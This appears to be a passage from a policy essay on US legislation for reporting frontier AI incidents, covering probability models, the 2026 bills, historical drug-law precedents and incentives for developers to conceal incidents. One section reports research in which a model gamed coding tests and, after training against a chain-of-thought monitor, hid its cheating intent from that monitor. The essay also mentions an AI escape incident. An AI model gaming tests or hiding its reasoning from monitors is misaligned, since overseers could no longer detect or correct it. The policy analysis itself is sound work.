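Assuming that the events are independent favors the case for waiting. If all three happen at one company that reports either everything or nothing, officials are no more likely to receive a report than if there were only one event. The chance of at least one report is then 30%, and the chance of a report without a catastrophe is about 26%. If the danger also grows with each generation of models, so that the chance of catastrophe is 5%, then 10%, then 20%, the chance of getting through all three without a catastrophe falls from 86% to 68%.

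### Could government act in time?

A report helps only if officials can act on it before the next serious event. The executive branch can move quickly, as its June restrictions on Fable 5 showed, but Bullock notes that the problem apparently caught it by surprise.

Congress is much slower. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in July 2027, most of its measures would not take effect for another 18 months, about 30 months after OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 escape. If a serious event happened every three months, there would be ten in that time. If each had a 5% chance of being catastrophic, the probability that none would be is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

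The model can include this delay. At a 30% reporting rate, each event has a 28.5% chance of producing a warning without a catastrophe and a 5% chance of being a catastrophe. The chance that a warning comes first is therefore 28.5 ÷ 33.5, or about 85%. If ten more events occur after the warning and before the new rules take effect, the chance of avoiding catastrophe until the rules take effect falls to about 51%.

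Raising the reporting rate to 90% would improve that to only 57%. Cutting the delay to five events would improve it to 66% at the original reporting rate. So if Congress is this slow, speeding up the response helps more than tripling the share of events that officials hear about. Real events won't follow these numbers, but the comparison suggests that lawmakers who intend to wait should at least prepare their response in advance.

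### How events moved Congress in 2026

The first big shift in Washington came after Anthropic announced Mythos's capabilities in April. The news alarmed the White House and, according to Bullock, motivated Trahan to support the Great American AI Act. Evidence of what a model can do was therefore enough to change some minds without a disaster.

The timing suggests that the July escape prompted legislation. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported two new House bills on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Next Web wrote that the timing of the AI Kill Switch Act was "not a coincidence".

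The dates suggest that the escape had a more limited effect. Virtualization Review points out that the posted draft of the Kill Switch bill is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft from June. The escape gave the sponsors a vivid example and may have affected when they introduced their bills, but they had already done most of the writing.

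Lawmakers kept pushing for legislation as incidents continued. In an interview his office posted in August, Rep. Ted Lieu said that continuing hacks made it more urgent to pass the Kill Switch bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In mid-September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

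That same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but warned that the process might not be quick.

White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that OpenAI and xAI backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development. However, David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, objected to it.

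By early December, Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, though this general support does not settle which bill should pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push the next Congress toward lighter rules.

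### Two drug laws that followed disasters

In the fall of 1937, a liquid antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent without testing whether the mixture was safe, and no federal law required such a test. A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been before Congress since 1933. It passed in June 1938 and required companies to show the government that a new drug was safe before selling it.

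The next major reform came in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The United States had few cases, largely because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used the 1938 law to keep the drug off the market while asking for better evidence. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, and it became law less than three months after the press reported Kelsey's role.

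Both disasters helped pass bills that already existed, much as the July escape helped the sponsors of the House AI bills. If Kefauver had waited for thalidomide before drafting his bill, the public might have lost interest before it was ready. Lawmakers who prefer to wait for an incident before imposing duties therefore have a reason to draft them now.

The first case also shows how deadly a warning can be. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more people than SB 53's casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk. If Congress acts only after an event of that size, waiting for a warning lets the catastrophe happen first. Thalidomide was a near miss for the United States only because Congress had imposed a duty 24 years earlier.

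These cases might overstate how often disasters lead to laws, because people tend to remember the ones that did. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous spill, but Congress never passed a major new law on offshore drilling safety.

### Incentives to conceal

The more an incident costs a developer, the more reason the developer has to hide it. If Congress required an automatic 45-day suspension after any theft of model weights, reporting a theft could cost Cedar, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue, about $2.5 billion.

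Suppose Cedar hides the theft instead, and officials have a 20% chance of finding out after 100 days. If they did, Cedar would face the same suspension, plus a fine of up to $100 million under the July bill's daily penalty. The expected cost of hiding the theft is 20% of $2.6 billion, or about $520 million, so Cedar would save almost $2 billion on average compared with reporting it.

Congress could try to remove that advantage with a larger fine, but at a 20% chance of discovery, the fine would have to be about $10 billion. If protected whistleblowers and better records raised the chance to 50%, $2.5 billion would be enough. It may be easier to shorten the suspension for companies that report promptly. If a prompt report cut it to five days, reporting would cost Cedar about $270 million, roughly half the expected cost of hiding the theft.

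Executives may have reasons besides money to report a theft, such as fear of prison or a belief that hiding it is wrong. But companies rarely have to decide whether to conceal an obvious crime. More often, they have an ambiguous event and a definition that their lawyers can read either way. A large automatic penalty would encourage them to choose the reading that avoids a report.

Current bills do little to reward companies for disclosing incidents. The July bill's reporting section gives no immunity for a prompt report. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 15 days to report a covered incident, and the report could lead to a shutdown order. The House text does have the Secretary consider voluntary disclosure when setting a penalty, but this applies only to disclosing a violation of the act, and a company can have an incident without committing a violation.

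Thierer also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. A representative of the Future Society, a nonprofit, told Bloomberg Government that a well-designed system would reduce that risk, because companies in court need to show that they acted reasonably. A prompt report could help a company show this, but it could also give plaintiffs the facts they need. Representative Moran's bill would address the risk more directly by keeping incident reports out of evidence.

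Immunity for developers that promptly report incidents needs limits. As in aviation, it could protect a company from government penalties for unintentional failures, but not if the company ignored a known weakness. It should not stop victims from suing for compensation. Congress could also limit immunity to developers that report an incident before anyone else exposes it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to report the July escape before Hugging Face published its own account.

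### Training models to hide misbehavior

Penalties can also affect how developers train their models. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read the first model's written reasoning and could often detect the plan to cheat.

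The researchers then penalized the first model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to cheat, and the monitor missed most of the cheating.

A company that faced a suspension each time its monitors caught a model deceiving it would have a reason to train the model against those monitors, even if nobody there wanted a more deceptive model. A law could reduce this danger by requiring developers to keep at least one monitor out of training. It could also penalize developers less for misbehavior they find and report themselves than for harm that outsiders discover.

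### Rules that tighten automatically

Automatic tightening would remove most of the delay between a warning and a response, because Congress would already have voted. In the illustrative model, new restrictions would have about an 85% chance of being in place before a catastrophe if they took effect immediately after the first report, compared with 51% after a delay of ten events.

A rule that waits for an incident might also be easier to pass than one that applies at once. Suppose a security requirement would take effect only after a theft of model weights, and would then cost the industry $1 billion. A senator who thinks there is a 5% chance of a theft would put the expected cost at $50 million, while a senator who thinks a theft is likely would expect the requirement to take effect when the country needs it. Both could vote for the bill without agreeing about the risk.

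Banking law has a similar system. In the 1980s, regulators let many failing savings and loan associations stay open, which increased the eventual losses. A 1991 law requires regulators to restrict a bank's growth and dividends as its capital falls below set levels. If the capital nearly runs out, they must usually close the bank within months. The law gives officials less room to delay unpopular decisions.

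Rules that require regulators to act when a bank's capital falls too low have had mixed results. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that they had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis, partly because a bank's capital often falls only after other signs of trouble. An AI incident can also come after other warning signs, and it is harder to define than a capital ratio, which banks report every quarter and examiners can check.

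Automatic tightening should therefore depend on events that are clear and hard to hide, such as an escape into another company's systems. Deception that a developer finds on its own computers is a poor trigger, because the developer could easily keep it secret. For events of that kind, a protected report would probably give officials more information than an automatic penalty.

Congress would also have to decide which companies face tighter rules after an incident. If a theft from Cedar tightened the rules only for Cedar, its competitors would have a reason to improve their own security, but Cedar would have more to gain from hiding the theft. If the rules tightened for everyone, careful companies would face stricter rules because of Cedar's mistake. It would be sensible to require repairs from the company that failed and new testing from every developer whose models might have the same flaw.

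The response should also have a clear end. A fixed suspension punishes a company that repairs the problem in a day as much as one that does nothing. A better rule would require a developer to pass an outside security review before starting its next large training run, so that the delay would depend mostly on how long the repair takes.

Even a well-designed incident trigger can't replace every duty that applies before an incident. Developers need monitoring and logs already in place, or nobody will know that an incident has happened. There must also already be an office able to read the report and auditors able to check the repair. The July bill would define incidents, require developers to report them and establish licensed verifiers. Congress could connect these provisions by requiring any developer that reports a theft of weights to have a licensed verifier approve its security before it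 trains a larger model.
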